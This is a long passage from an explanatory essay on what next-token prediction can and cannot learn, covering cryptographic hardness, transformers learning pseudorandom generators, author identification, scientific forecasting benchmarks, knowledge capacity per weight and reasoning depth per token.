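Suppose a program picks two random primes, each exactly 1,024 binary digits long, and prints them with their product. There are 2¹⁰²³ numbers of that length and about one in 710 is prime, so there are roughly 2¹⁰¹³·⁵ primes to choose from. Each prime carries about 1,014 bits of information, and the two together about 2,027. If the primes are printed first, any predictor that can multiply can calculate the product from them.

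If the product comes first, a predictor with unlimited computation still loses 2,027 bits. It loses 2,026 on the product, because swapping the primes gives the same product, and 1 on which prime the program prints first. An efficient predictor loses more on both the product and the factors. It can't distinguish products of two large primes from most other odd numbers of that size, so it loses about 2,046 bits on the product. If it then treats the first factor as a random prime, it loses another 1,014 bits on that factor and then finds the second by division.

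Suppose the earlier program, which stretches a 128-bit seed into a million binary digits, prints both the seed and the digits. If it prints the seed first, both predictors can compute the digits from it and lose nothing on them. If it prints the digits first, the unlimited predictor can list all 2¹²⁸ seeds and cross off those that disagree with each digit. Each digit eliminates about half of the remaining seeds, so this predictor loses roughly 1 bit on each of the first 128 digits and almost nothing after that. The efficient predictor loses 1 bit on every digit and still can't predict the seed that follows.

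| Text | Loss of an unlimited predictor (bits) | Loss of an efficient predictor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two primes, then their product | 2,027 | 2,027 |
| The product, then the two primes | 2,027 | about 3,060 |
| A seed, then a million digits | 128 | 128 |
| A million digits, then the seed | 128 | about 1,000,128 |

Coppersmith's shortcut, which calculates the second half of a factor from the first, would reduce the 3,060 to about 2,560. No comparable shortcut exists for a secure generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that efficient predictors can save at most about 2 bits on the entire output, plus a small allowance for imperfections in the generator. Printing ten million digits from the same seed, instead of one million, would make the gap ten times as large.

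As in the party host example, the order of a text can matter to an efficient predictor even though it doesn't matter to a Bayes-optimal one. Finzi and colleagues prove this for one-way functions that rearrange the strings of a given length, so that each output has exactly one input. An efficient predictor's total loss is always higher when the output comes first. So an efficient model that predicts such text correctly when the input comes first can't obey Bayes' rule, because otherwise it could use the rule to work out the right probabilities for the reverse order too.

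Trained models show the same asymmetry on a small scale. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with small primes and their products, in which one model read the text forwards and another read it backwards. The forward model, which had to multiply, had a total loss of 22.2 nats, while the backward model, which had to factor, had a total loss of 30.2. Seeing the product reduced the backward model's loss on a prime from 8.98 nats to 8.41, a saving of less than 1 bit. A loss of 8.98 nats corresponds to only about 8,000 equally likely primes, and a short program could try them all, so factoring was feasible at this size but the model hadn't learned to do it. The forward model hadn't fully learned to multiply either, and its loss was 4.55 nats higher than necessary.

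Finzi and colleagues ran a cleaner test with eight steps of rule 30, the cellular automaton that their models had failed to predict at 48 steps. A model learned to predict the final row perfectly from the starting row, but it never reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the starting row from the final one. Mathematicians believe that rule 30 is one-way, though nobody has proved it.

### Logical formulas and their solutions

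Prediction can be infeasible even without cryptography. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) constructs a distribution of texts that are easy to check as a whole but hard to predict token by token. Each text is a logical formula followed by values that make it true.

One of their examples is the formula "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)", followed by 1101, which means that A, B and D are true and C is false. To check the text, a program only has to put the values into the formula. To predict the first value, it has to work out what fraction of the solutions have A true. Of the 16 possible combinations, 11 make the formula true, and A is true in 8 of those 11, so the correct probability of a 1 is 8/11. With 300 variables there would be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and every known method would need an impossibly long search for some formulas.

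The proof shows that a predictor good enough for these texts could solve a famously hard problem, deciding whether a formula has a solution. Given any formula F, we can add a new variable A and write a second formula that is true only when either all the variables, including A, are false, or A and F are both true. This second formula always has a solution in which A is false, but it has one in which A is true only if F has a solution. So if the predictor gives the correct probability that A is true, F has a solution exactly when that probability is above zero.

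Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient program can do this for every formula, even with a moderately long list of precomputed hints, such as a model's weights. On that assumption, Lin and colleagues show that no model can give the right probabilities if its size and running time grow only as a power of the text's length. More training can't help, because the theorem holds however much data and computation go into choosing the weights. Such a model also can't get every probability right to within a fixed factor, such as 2 or 1,000.

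Lin and colleagues describe three ways around the limit, each with a drawback. A model can score complete texts without giving next-token probabilities, but it then generates text slowly. It can store the answers in advance, but the storage grows exponentially. Or it can choose some hidden values before it starts writing. For these texts, it would pick a solution first and then write a formula to fit. But scoring someone else's text may then require the same long sum over hidden values as in a Bayesian network.

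The theorem guarantees only that every such model fails on some formulas, possibly only on long ones. Lin and colleagues don't know whether most easily checked kinds of text cause the same failures. Cryptography needs a stronger guarantee, because a cipher would be useless if only a few of its keys were hard to find. If one-way functions exist, prediction is infeasible for nearly all the texts built from them.

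### Generators that transformers can learn

Many everyday programs use pseudorandom generators that don't need to keep secrets, and transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can learn some of these. The simplest is the linear congruential generator. It multiplies the current number by a, adds c and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number m, called the modulus. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 7, it gives

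7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, ...

The sequence looks disorderly, but odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after dividing by 4 repeat the pattern 3, 2, 1, 0. In binary, the last digit repeats every 2 steps, the last two digits every 4 steps, and so on.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found that transformers learn this pattern. A model trained on sequences with m = 2,048 looked back by the largest power of two that fit in its context (1, 2, 4, 8 or more steps) and copied the digits that had to be the same. Its accuracy jumped each time the context became long enough for the next power. With a fixed modulus, models learned to continue sequences with values of a and c that weren't in the training data, for moduli up to 2³², or about 4 billion. When the modulus was also new, they succeeded only up to about 2¹⁶, or 65,536,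 and needed at least three layers. Those models estimated the modulus from the largest number so far in the sequence.

Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict because they scramble each number and output only part of it. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained models with up to about 50 million weights to predict them, and succeeded for moduli up to 2²², or about 4 million. The models worked out unfamiliar values of a and c from the context, whereas published attacks assume that a and m are known. For moduli of 2²⁰ and above, training directly on the target generator stalled. The models improved only if they started from the weights of a model trained on a smaller modulus and saw some easier sequences from that modulus early in training.

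The context a model needed to predict with 90% accuracy also grew with m, to about ½√m numbers, or 1,024 for m = 2²². The default version in the programming library NumPy has m = 2¹²⁸. If the same trend held, a model would need about 9 quintillion numbers of context to predict it, and even that generator isn't designed to resist a determined attacker.

### Factoring records and quantum computers

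Factoring is only presumed to be hard, and the record has risen. In early September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 decimal digits (862 bits). Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that the computation took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many processors, at an estimated cost of $414,000. AI coding agents helped write and tune the software, but the method was the number field sieve, which was already the best one known. Later that month, according to Freedom Bunker, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics processors. It is the largest number of this kind with an announced factorization.

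The product of two 1,024-bit primes has up to 2,048 binary digits, the size commonly used for RSA encryption. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking a key of that size would take roughly ten billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260. At the end of November 2026, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was examining rumours that an AI lab had broken such a key, but no lab had claimed to have done so.

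A large quantum computer would remove most of the gap in the factoring example, because it could factor such numbers efficiently with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* describes this as a likelier threat to RSA than more months of ordinary computing. Existing quantum computers are far too small, and Cook says they can't yet factor 21 without cheating.

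The other examples would still hold against a quantum computer. The best known general quantum attack on a cipher takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, so doubling the key length restores the original security. The argument about prediction doesn't depend on any particular code. It fails only if one-way functions don't exist, in which case nearly all modern cryptography would fail too.

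### What training can learn from unpredictable text

If one-way functions exist, the ability to write a text puts no limit on the ability needed to predict it, so Patel's argument about imitators can't be right as a general rule. A program can write a key and a ciphertext almost instantly, but a predictor that sees only the ciphertext would need an astronomical amount of computation to do better than chance. A longer key increases that amount as much as we like.

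These examples barely support the case for superhuman language models, though. Such strings are a tiny share of human text, so they add almost nothing to the average loss, and they add the same amount for a mediocre model as for the best one anyone could build.

A model can learn to recognize a hash and spread its probability evenly over the 16 possible hexadecimal digits, which gives a loss of 4 bits per character. After that, it can reduce its loss by almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues give configuration files full of hashes and randomly generated keys as an example of data with negligible learnable content. The exceptions are strings that many pages repeat, such as the hash of an empty file, which a model can memorize.

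Training also wouldn't lead a model to break the code. Gradient descent works by small improvements, so a half-learned skill has to reduce the loss at least slightly. This happens with the simple generators, where a model that has learned only that odd and even numbers alternate reduces the loss by 1 bit on each number. SHA3, by contrast, scrambles its data 24 times in succession. A model that had learned 23 of those rounds would predict the hash no better than a model that had learned none, even when the input comes first and the hash would be easy to compute. The stalled training runs of Tao and Barkeshli suggest that the training signal can become too weak for gradient descent to follow long before a generator is secure.

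Failing to predict hashes, ciphertexts and factorizations doesn't indicate low intelligence, since the best cryptographers can't predict them either. A model's success at codebreaking also wouldn't show up in its next-token prediction loss. For example, Claude helped Weis factor an 896-bit number through a huge computation, which differs from guessing a factor's digits as they appear in text.

A model can still learn from text that is harder to predict than to write, provided that its predictions can improve gradually. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats. In one, the moves came before the final position, so a model could work out the position by tracking the pieces. In the other, the position came first, and the model had to infer how the game might have reached it. The two formats gave similar results with little computation, but with more, the models that saw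 the position first had a higher loss and yet learned more structure, probably because they needed a richer representation of the board.

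## What a predictor must infer about authors and the world

Most text contains a good deal of evidence about what caused it. The spelling in a letter can suggest where the writer grew up, and a ship's log can suggest what the weather was like. These causes also affect the rest of the text, so a predictor that infers them will predict the rest better. Hashes are an exception, because a feasible predictor can infer almost nothing about a hash's input from the hash.

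Sutskever told Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that to compress the statistics of text, a model has to understand what in the world produces them. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas produce what they write, so he thought a model could deduce these from next-token prediction, and perhaps even extrapolate to a person wiser than any in its data.

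In a public conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the same month, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective announces that the name of the culprit is ___. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a predictor that hasn't followed the plot has a loss of 3 bits on the name, while one that has solved the case has almost none.

So predicting a single token can require understanding a whole book. But a detective novelist usually leaves enough clues for a careful reader to identify the culprit, so this prediction doesn't require superhuman intelligence. A model could also save some of the 3 bits just by learning that the most obvious suspect is rarely guilty.

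The essay *Simulators*, by janus, makes the broader claim that what a model can learn from a dataset is limited by the structure of the world that all the data together imply, not by the ability of the best contributor. Suppose a thousand visitors to a town each write a diary about one walk. None of them knows the whole town, but a model that has pieced together the map from the diaries can predict that a walker who turns left at the mill will reach the church, even if no earlier diary describes that route. Janus conceded that such knowledge might be hard to extract. *The Limit of Language Models* takes up the same thesis and adds that models may never reach this theoretical limit in practice.

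### The price of not knowing the cause

Bayes' rule shows how much a predictor loses by not knowing what caused a text. If x is the text and z is its cause, then for a predictor that updates correctly

loss without knowing z − loss knowing z = log₂ [P(z | x) / P(z)]

In the example of the managers' references, the reader's probability that the letter was a warning rose from 20% to 94%, so not knowing the manager's intention added log₂ (0.94/0.2), or 2.2 bits, to the reader's prediction loss. Since no probability can exceed 1, this extra loss can never be more than log₂ (1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, however long the letter is. For a reader who never updated the 20%, the extra loss would typically keep growing as the letter went on.

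Not knowing the cause therefore adds to a predictor's loss about once per text if the predictor infers the cause, but throughout the text if it doesn't, so a low loss on long texts is evidence of inference. But the equation also implies that if two causes give a text exactly the same probability, the text can't help a predictor tell them apart, and telling them apart wouldn't have helped it predict the text.

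### Beliefs inside small transformers

The argument so far is about probabilities, and a model might get those right without containing anything that resembles a belief about causes. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such beliefs in small transformers that they trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence was generated by a hidden Markov model, which moves between a few hidden states and emits a token with every move. The transformer received only the tokens.

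Their simplest illustration is a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Suppose a predictor starts at an unknown point in this cycle:

- If it sees 0 and then 1, it can work out that the next digit is the random one, because a fixed 0 always comes straight after the random digit. The digit after next must then be 0.
- If it sees 1 and then 0, that 0 could be either the random digit or the fixed 0, with equal probability. The next two digits will be 0 and 1 in one case, and 1 and a random digit in the other.

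Either way, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The predictor still has to keep track of which situation it is in, because that affects its later predictions.

A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the hidden states, based on the tokens so far. Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief states for two more complicated machines, then tested whether a linear formula could recover them from the transformer's internal activity. For a machine with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the formula recovered the same fractal from the transformer. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared on sequences that the researchers hadn't used to fit the formula, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

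The other machine had 36 belief states, many of which gave identical probabilities for the next token. The transformer still represented those states differently, although it didn't need to distinguish them to predict the next token. The distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between the correct belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set explains). The match with the next-token probabilities was much weaker, at 0.31.

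Training on next tokens can therefore give a model more information about hidden causes than it needs to predict the next token alone. This experiment doesn't prove that the transformer used everything the formula could recover. The machines also had only a few hidden states, whereas nobody could list all the hidden causes of a newspaper article.

### What text reveals about its author

For ordinary text, the author is the easiest hidden cause to check. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that a model can often identify who wrote a new text from what it learned about that person elsewhere. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named who wrote 32 of 34 stories. Google's Argon model then rewrote each story twice, and Opus 5.5 still named an average of 27.5 authors. Because the rewriting changed the wording, Opus 5.5 probably relied partly on the subject matter or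 plots.

Opus 5.5 had rated these authors as very familiar, so the result provides little evidence about obscure writers. According to the paper, more people will probably become identifiable as models improve. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, also identified news articles' authors with high accuracy by combining statistical measurements of style with a language model's reasoning.

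Text also contains evidence about its author's abilities and personality. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, analysed short essays that children had written at age 11 about their aspirations. The essays predicted the children's cognitive ability and eventual level of education about as well as their teachers' assessments did, and better than genetic data. Wolfram made these predictions with a separate statistical model, trained on measurements of the text that included representations from language models. So the essays contain this information, but the study doesn't establish that a language model uses it to predict the next word.

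Other studies test the language model's own inferences. *The AI interviewer* reports that language models inferred people's personality traits from free-form chats more accurately than earlier methods trained for the task. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a study that gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and asked them to answer a social survey as each person would. The models matched people's original answers 85% as accurately as the people did when they retook the survey two weeks later. If a person repeated 80% of their own answers, the model would match 68%. Some of this accuracy probably comes from knowing which groups a person belongs to, rather than from anything particular to that person.

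### Results that nobody knew in advance

Unlike the authorship of a text, the result of a new experiment is unknown to everyone until someone runs it. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used a benchmark called BrainBench to test whether models could predict such results. It consists of 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, each in two versions, one with the real result and one with a different result that still makes sense. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a companion set in which GPT-4 made the changes, such as turning "decreases" into "increases".

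The researchers measured each model's perplexity on both versions, without asking it any questions, and counted the less surprising version as its answer, so BrainBench directly tests text prediction. Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. The neuroscientists' accuracy was only 66.2% even on the fifth of answers where they claimed the most expertise. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as larger ones, and base models did slightly better than versions with chat training.

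We can convert these accuracies into log loss by treating them as calibrated probabilities. If a predictor is right with frequency a and always assigns probability a to the version it chooses, its average loss is −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a).

| Predictor | Accuracy | Loss per result (bits) | Saving over a coin toss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Neuroscientists | 63.4% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
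| Language models | 81.4% | 0.69 | 0.31 |

On this measure, the models extracted about six times as much information about the results as the experts did. The conversion is rough, because Luo and colleagues showed that more confident answers were more often correct but did not show that the confidence levels matched the actual odds. The models' advantage of 0.25 bits is also tiny compared with the total loss on an abstract. Over 300 tokens, it is less than 0.001 bits per token, so a model could go from expert level to well above it with hardly any change in average loss.

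Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the BrainBench abstracts. Text that a general-purpose compressor compresses poorly but a model predicts well has probably been in the model's training data many times. The Gettysburg Address fit this pattern, unlike the BrainBench abstracts. Models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, which would have had less time to enter the training data.

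It is harder to say what the models understood. They did much worse when given only the sentence containing the result, so they must have used the background and methods. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, which suggests that success doesn't require reading a paper the way a scientist does. The abstracts' authors also knew their results when they wrote the opening sentences and may have hinted at them, so a model could score well partly by inferring what they had found rather than how brains work. The neuroscientists could read any such hints too, though, and made less use of them.

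### Newer tests of research and forecasting

Models did less well on *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a broader test with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered between 14% and 26% correctly without web access, and human experts scored about 20%. The scores are much lower than on BrainBench partly because most questions required a number or a written explanation rather than a choice between options.

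The experts judged their own reliability much better than the models did. They were right about 80% of the time on the questions they rated most answerable without doing the experiment, and about 5% of the time on those they rated least answerable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. On BrainBench, by contrast, the models' confidence did track their accuracy, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities the models assigned to the text, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate themselves from 1 to 5. A model's probabilities may contain information about its reliability that its stated rating leaves out.

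A more recent test used machine-learning experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to programs for eight prediction tasks, such as estimating taxi fares. Five models then predicted the score each change would produce. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49 (up from 0.35 with less reasoning), and correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. The study had no human forecasters, so we can't tell from it whether this performance is superhuman.

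Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But a perfectly calibrated predictor with incomplete information would also appear to underestimate the largest changes, because it couldn't know in advance which changes would turn out so well. With an R² of 0.49, it would typically have predicted only about 0.98 standard deviations in those cases. The published figures imply that the real changes averaged about 80% of the size Opus 5.5 predicted, so its predictions were slightly too large.

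Social science is a natural subject for a predictor of human text because its results depend on how people respond. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* describes a test using 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated participants' answers under each condition, and the researchers compared the simulated effects with 469 real ones. Its predictions were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people, even for studies that were not yet public when its training data ended. In an earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. However, GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects.

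*The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

News events raise a similar problem, since an article may report an outcome that nobody could have predicted with certainty. According to Bansal and colleagues, earlier research found that language models give probabilities too close to 50% when forecasting such events, which adds to their excess loss.

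Ordinary training probably rewards forecasting less than these tests suggest. Developers usually mix documents from different dates, so a model may learn who won an election from one article before it has to predict the result in another. It can then reduce its loss by remembering the winner instead of working out who was likely to win.

### When several causes fit the same text

Even an ideal predictor can't always work out the causes behind a text. Suppose the diaries of 100 villagers show that 30 of the 40 who drink tea in the evening sleep badly, compared with 12 of the 60 who don't. Perhaps tea keeps people awake, or perhaps people who can't sleep get up and make tea. Both explanations fit the diaries equally well, but if the village banned tea, the share of bad sleepers should fall from 42% to 20% under the first and stay at 42% under the second.

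More diaries of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right, because each explanation would predict them equally well, and a model in training can't test the explanations by taking away the tea for a week. This limits the claim that prediction reveals "the underlying reality" behind a text. When the data come from millions of authors and contain many errors, a very large number of explanations may remain possible.

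Written reports of experiments make this limit less severe. If another village had already banned tea and published the results, a model could learn from them without running its own trial. But the model can't choose which experiments people do, and for many questions nobody has done an experiment that would answer them.

Real models can also learn a wrong explanation without anyone noticing. Schlegelmilch and Dome's *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) studied statistical models that predict people's behaviour from language-model representations of written task descriptions. These models often relied on accidental patterns in the data. They passed the standard checks but failed under new experimental conditions, and sometimes predicted the reverse of the true relationship.

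A predictor can still benefit from understanding both explanations without determining which is right. Suppose a newspaper article says that, after the ban, the share of villagers who slept badly was ___%. A predictor with no basis for favoring any number might spread its probability evenly over the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, for a loss of 6.7 bits. One that uses both explanations can give 20 and 42 a probability of one half each, for a loss of 1 bit if either explanation is right.

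To save those 5.7 bits, the predictor has to generate both explanations, work out what each implies about a situation the diaries never describe, and estimate how likely each is. This is easy with two explanations and simple arithmetic, but an unsolved question in genetics or history may have thousands of possible explanations, including many that nobody has written down. Giving the correct odds would then require much of the reasoning that scientists and historians do before they run a decisive experiment or find a decisive document.

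## Breadth of knowledge and depth of reasoning

A predictor can lower its loss by knowing more or by reasoning further before it predicts a token. These two sentences show the difference:

- "The Icelandic word for computer is ___"
- "A coin is under cup 1 of five. Swap cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 5 and 2, then 2 and 4. The coin is now under cup ___"

The Icelandic word is "tölva". It takes no reasoning to recall, but a reader who hasn't learned it could think for an hour and still not find it. The cup sentence contains everything a reader needs, but the reader has to follow the coin from cup 1 to 3, 5, 2 and 4. A predictor that can't do this has to guess among the five cups, which adds 2.3 bits to its loss.

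Breadth is the range of fields, languages, names and styles that a predictor knows. Depth is how long an inference it can carry out before predicting a single token. One can sometimes replace the other. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2¹⁰⁰. A model could either remember this 31-digit number or calculate it, so a correct answer doesn't show which it did.

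### How much a model can know

A predictor of all human text has to cover what any author might write about. Kulveit called GPT-4 "width superhuman" for this reason, and compared it with Amazon's recommendation system. One person would do worse than that system at recommending products to a hundred million customers, but would probably do better for a single customer they had studied closely. Kulveit also thought that humanity could predict text significantly better than GPT-4 if each person studied one other person and read everything that person had written. So GPT-4's advantage over an individual comes from covering many authors, which doesn't require understanding any one of them unusually well.

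A model has to keep all this knowledge in its weights. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much fits by training models on invented biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together take about 47 bits to specify. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored about 2 bits per weight, whatever their size or shape. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per weight.

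At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. They counted about 20 billion words and assumed that each carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average, an assumption that is hard to check.

The 2-bit figure also depends on the method. Morris and colleagues trained models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 from a similar experiment with random labels.

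Real training data are also much messier. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven junk tokens for every useful one, the models' capacity for useful facts they had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. It fell by only a factor of 2 when the useful text began with a special marker, much like a website's name, because the models learned which text to memorize.

### Rare facts

Most facts on the web appear in few documents. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they retrained a smaller model without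 the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy fell significantly on the questions that had previously had many such documents.

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated how many weights a model would need to match people on questions about rare facts. Their paper gives the number as a quadrillion in one place and over a quintillion in another. But the people could see the relevant Wikipedia text. When the researchers gave models the right paragraph too, the models no longer had trouble with rare facts.

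A model may also never learn a rare fact, however long it trains. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20% of the tokens, a model with 70 million weights learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, M, and does best to fill it with whatever reduces the average loss most. Suppose its excess loss on web text is A/Mᵅ, as in a typical scaling law. One more bit of capacity for web text then saves about αA/Mᵅ⁺¹ bits of loss per token. A bit spent on a fact that comes up with frequency f saves f. The fact is therefore worth storing only if

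f > αA/Mᵅ⁺¹

As the model grows, the threshold falls and rarer facts become worth learning. In the experiments, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer, less than the 19 times the theory predicted.

This account fits the order in which models learn. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, argue that models learn grammar first and then facts in order of frequency, and their experiments with models of different sizes show common facts coming before rare ones. Different models therefore tend to learn the same common facts. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, compared models with the same training data and found notable differences only on rare facts. But frequency doesn't fully determine which facts a model learns and keeps. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a model forgot some very common facts during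 training and learned some that had appeared fewer than ten times.

A falling loss doesn't guarantee that a model is learning facts, either. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training a small Llama model on the same documents for 100 passes. The model's perplexity fell and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts in the documents peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

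Larger models know some very obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from easy to very obscure. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. But even a model with 1.6 trillion weights couldn't reliably name a computer scientist's field and one of their works if the scientist had only 10 to 50 citations. Very few people could do that for a randomly chosen scientist, but the scientist's colleagues could.

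### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer does a huge number of calculations at once but can't start until the layer below has finished. A model with 80 layers goes through the same 80 stages whether the next token is a comma or the name of the murderer in a detective novel. It can start working on a problem while it reads earlier tokens, but this doesn't allow a longer chain of steps, because results only move up the stack.

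Yudkowsky used this limit to argue that prediction is hard. A person might spend an hour writing a rap battle, while the model has to predict each word in a single pass through its layers. Kulveit replied that people can improvise rap. A predictor also doesn't have to find the best rhyme, as the example of the poet showed.

A longer cup game shows more exactly what a single pass rules out. A model with 80 layers can follow many more than 80 swaps, because it doesn't have to take one step per swap. It can combine the first two swaps into one rearrangement of the cups while also combining the next two, and so on, then combine those results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. Eight swaps take three rounds of combining, and a thousand take ten.

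Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can solve problems of this kind with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They calculate that 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for up to 440,000. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, any transformer of practical size with a fixed number of layers must fail at some input length, though few authors describe as many as 440,000 swaps.

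Other calculations have no known shortcut. For example, repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by 55 turns 3 into 9, then 26, 16, 36 and so on. If we replace 55 with a 617-digit product of two secret primes, the only known way to find the millionth number without taking roughly a million steps is to factor the product. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls such problems "inherently serial" and argues that they occur in mathematical reasoning and physical simulation.

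A model can overcome the limit by writing down its intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, which can continue from where the last one stopped. In the cup game, it could follow one swap at a time by writing "3, 5, 2, 4". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything that a logic circuit with T gates can, if it writes T intermediate tokens. They also trained small transformers on rearrangements, repeated squaring and logic circuits. A few layers were enough when the models wrote out their steps, but models that didn't needed many layers or failed completely.

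But in ordinary training, the model can't write anything before it predicts the author's next token. Each prediction is easy if the author wrote down the coin's position after every swap, but if the author gave only the final position, the model has to track all the swaps in one pass. So how much depth of reasoning predicting a text takes depends partly on how much of the reasoning its author left out.

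### Letting a model think before it predicts

The log loss depends only on the final probabilities, so a model could in principle generate hidden reasoning before producing them. Eric Zelikman and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method called Quiet-STaR. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to generate a short piece of reasoning at every token of ordinary web text, and rewarded reasoning that made the following text more probable. The reasoning helped most with tokens that were hard to predict. The model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems also rose from 5.9% to 10.9%, although it had not trained on those problems.

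Later methods differ in what they reward. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out its reasoning and then predicts one token, and is rewarded only if that token matches the one the author wrote. This encourages correct guesses but not accurate probabilities. In the coffee example, where three in four writers put "milk", the model would get the most reward by always answering "milk".

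*RLP* (2025) instead rewards a thought by how much it raises the log probability of the author's token, compared with a version of the model that doesn't think. If a thought raises the probability of the correct cup from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The reward equals the reduction in log loss, so this method trains the model to reason in whatever way improves its predictions.

Another approach is to put the missing reasoning into the training data. In 2025, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues had a language model write the thoughts that might have led to each text, then trained models on the texts and thoughts together.

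These methods show that the fixed number of steps per token is a limit of ordinary models, not of text prediction. But a model that writes 100 tokens of notes before every token of text does roughly 100 times as much computation, and most of it is wasted on tokens that were already easy to predict.

### Plans that training may fail to teach

Even when a model has enough layers for a task, next-token training may not teach it the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, studied this with a star-shaped puzzle called the path-star task. The star might have five arms, each a chain of four numbered points leading out from the centre. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections between points, along with the number at the centre and the number at the tip of one arm. It has to write the path from the centre to that tip.

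A person can solve this by starting at the tip and working backwards, since each point has only one neighbour closer to the centre. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it must find the correct arm before it writes the first point. During training, it is given the correct first point before it predicts the second, so from there it only needs to look up which connection leads onwards.

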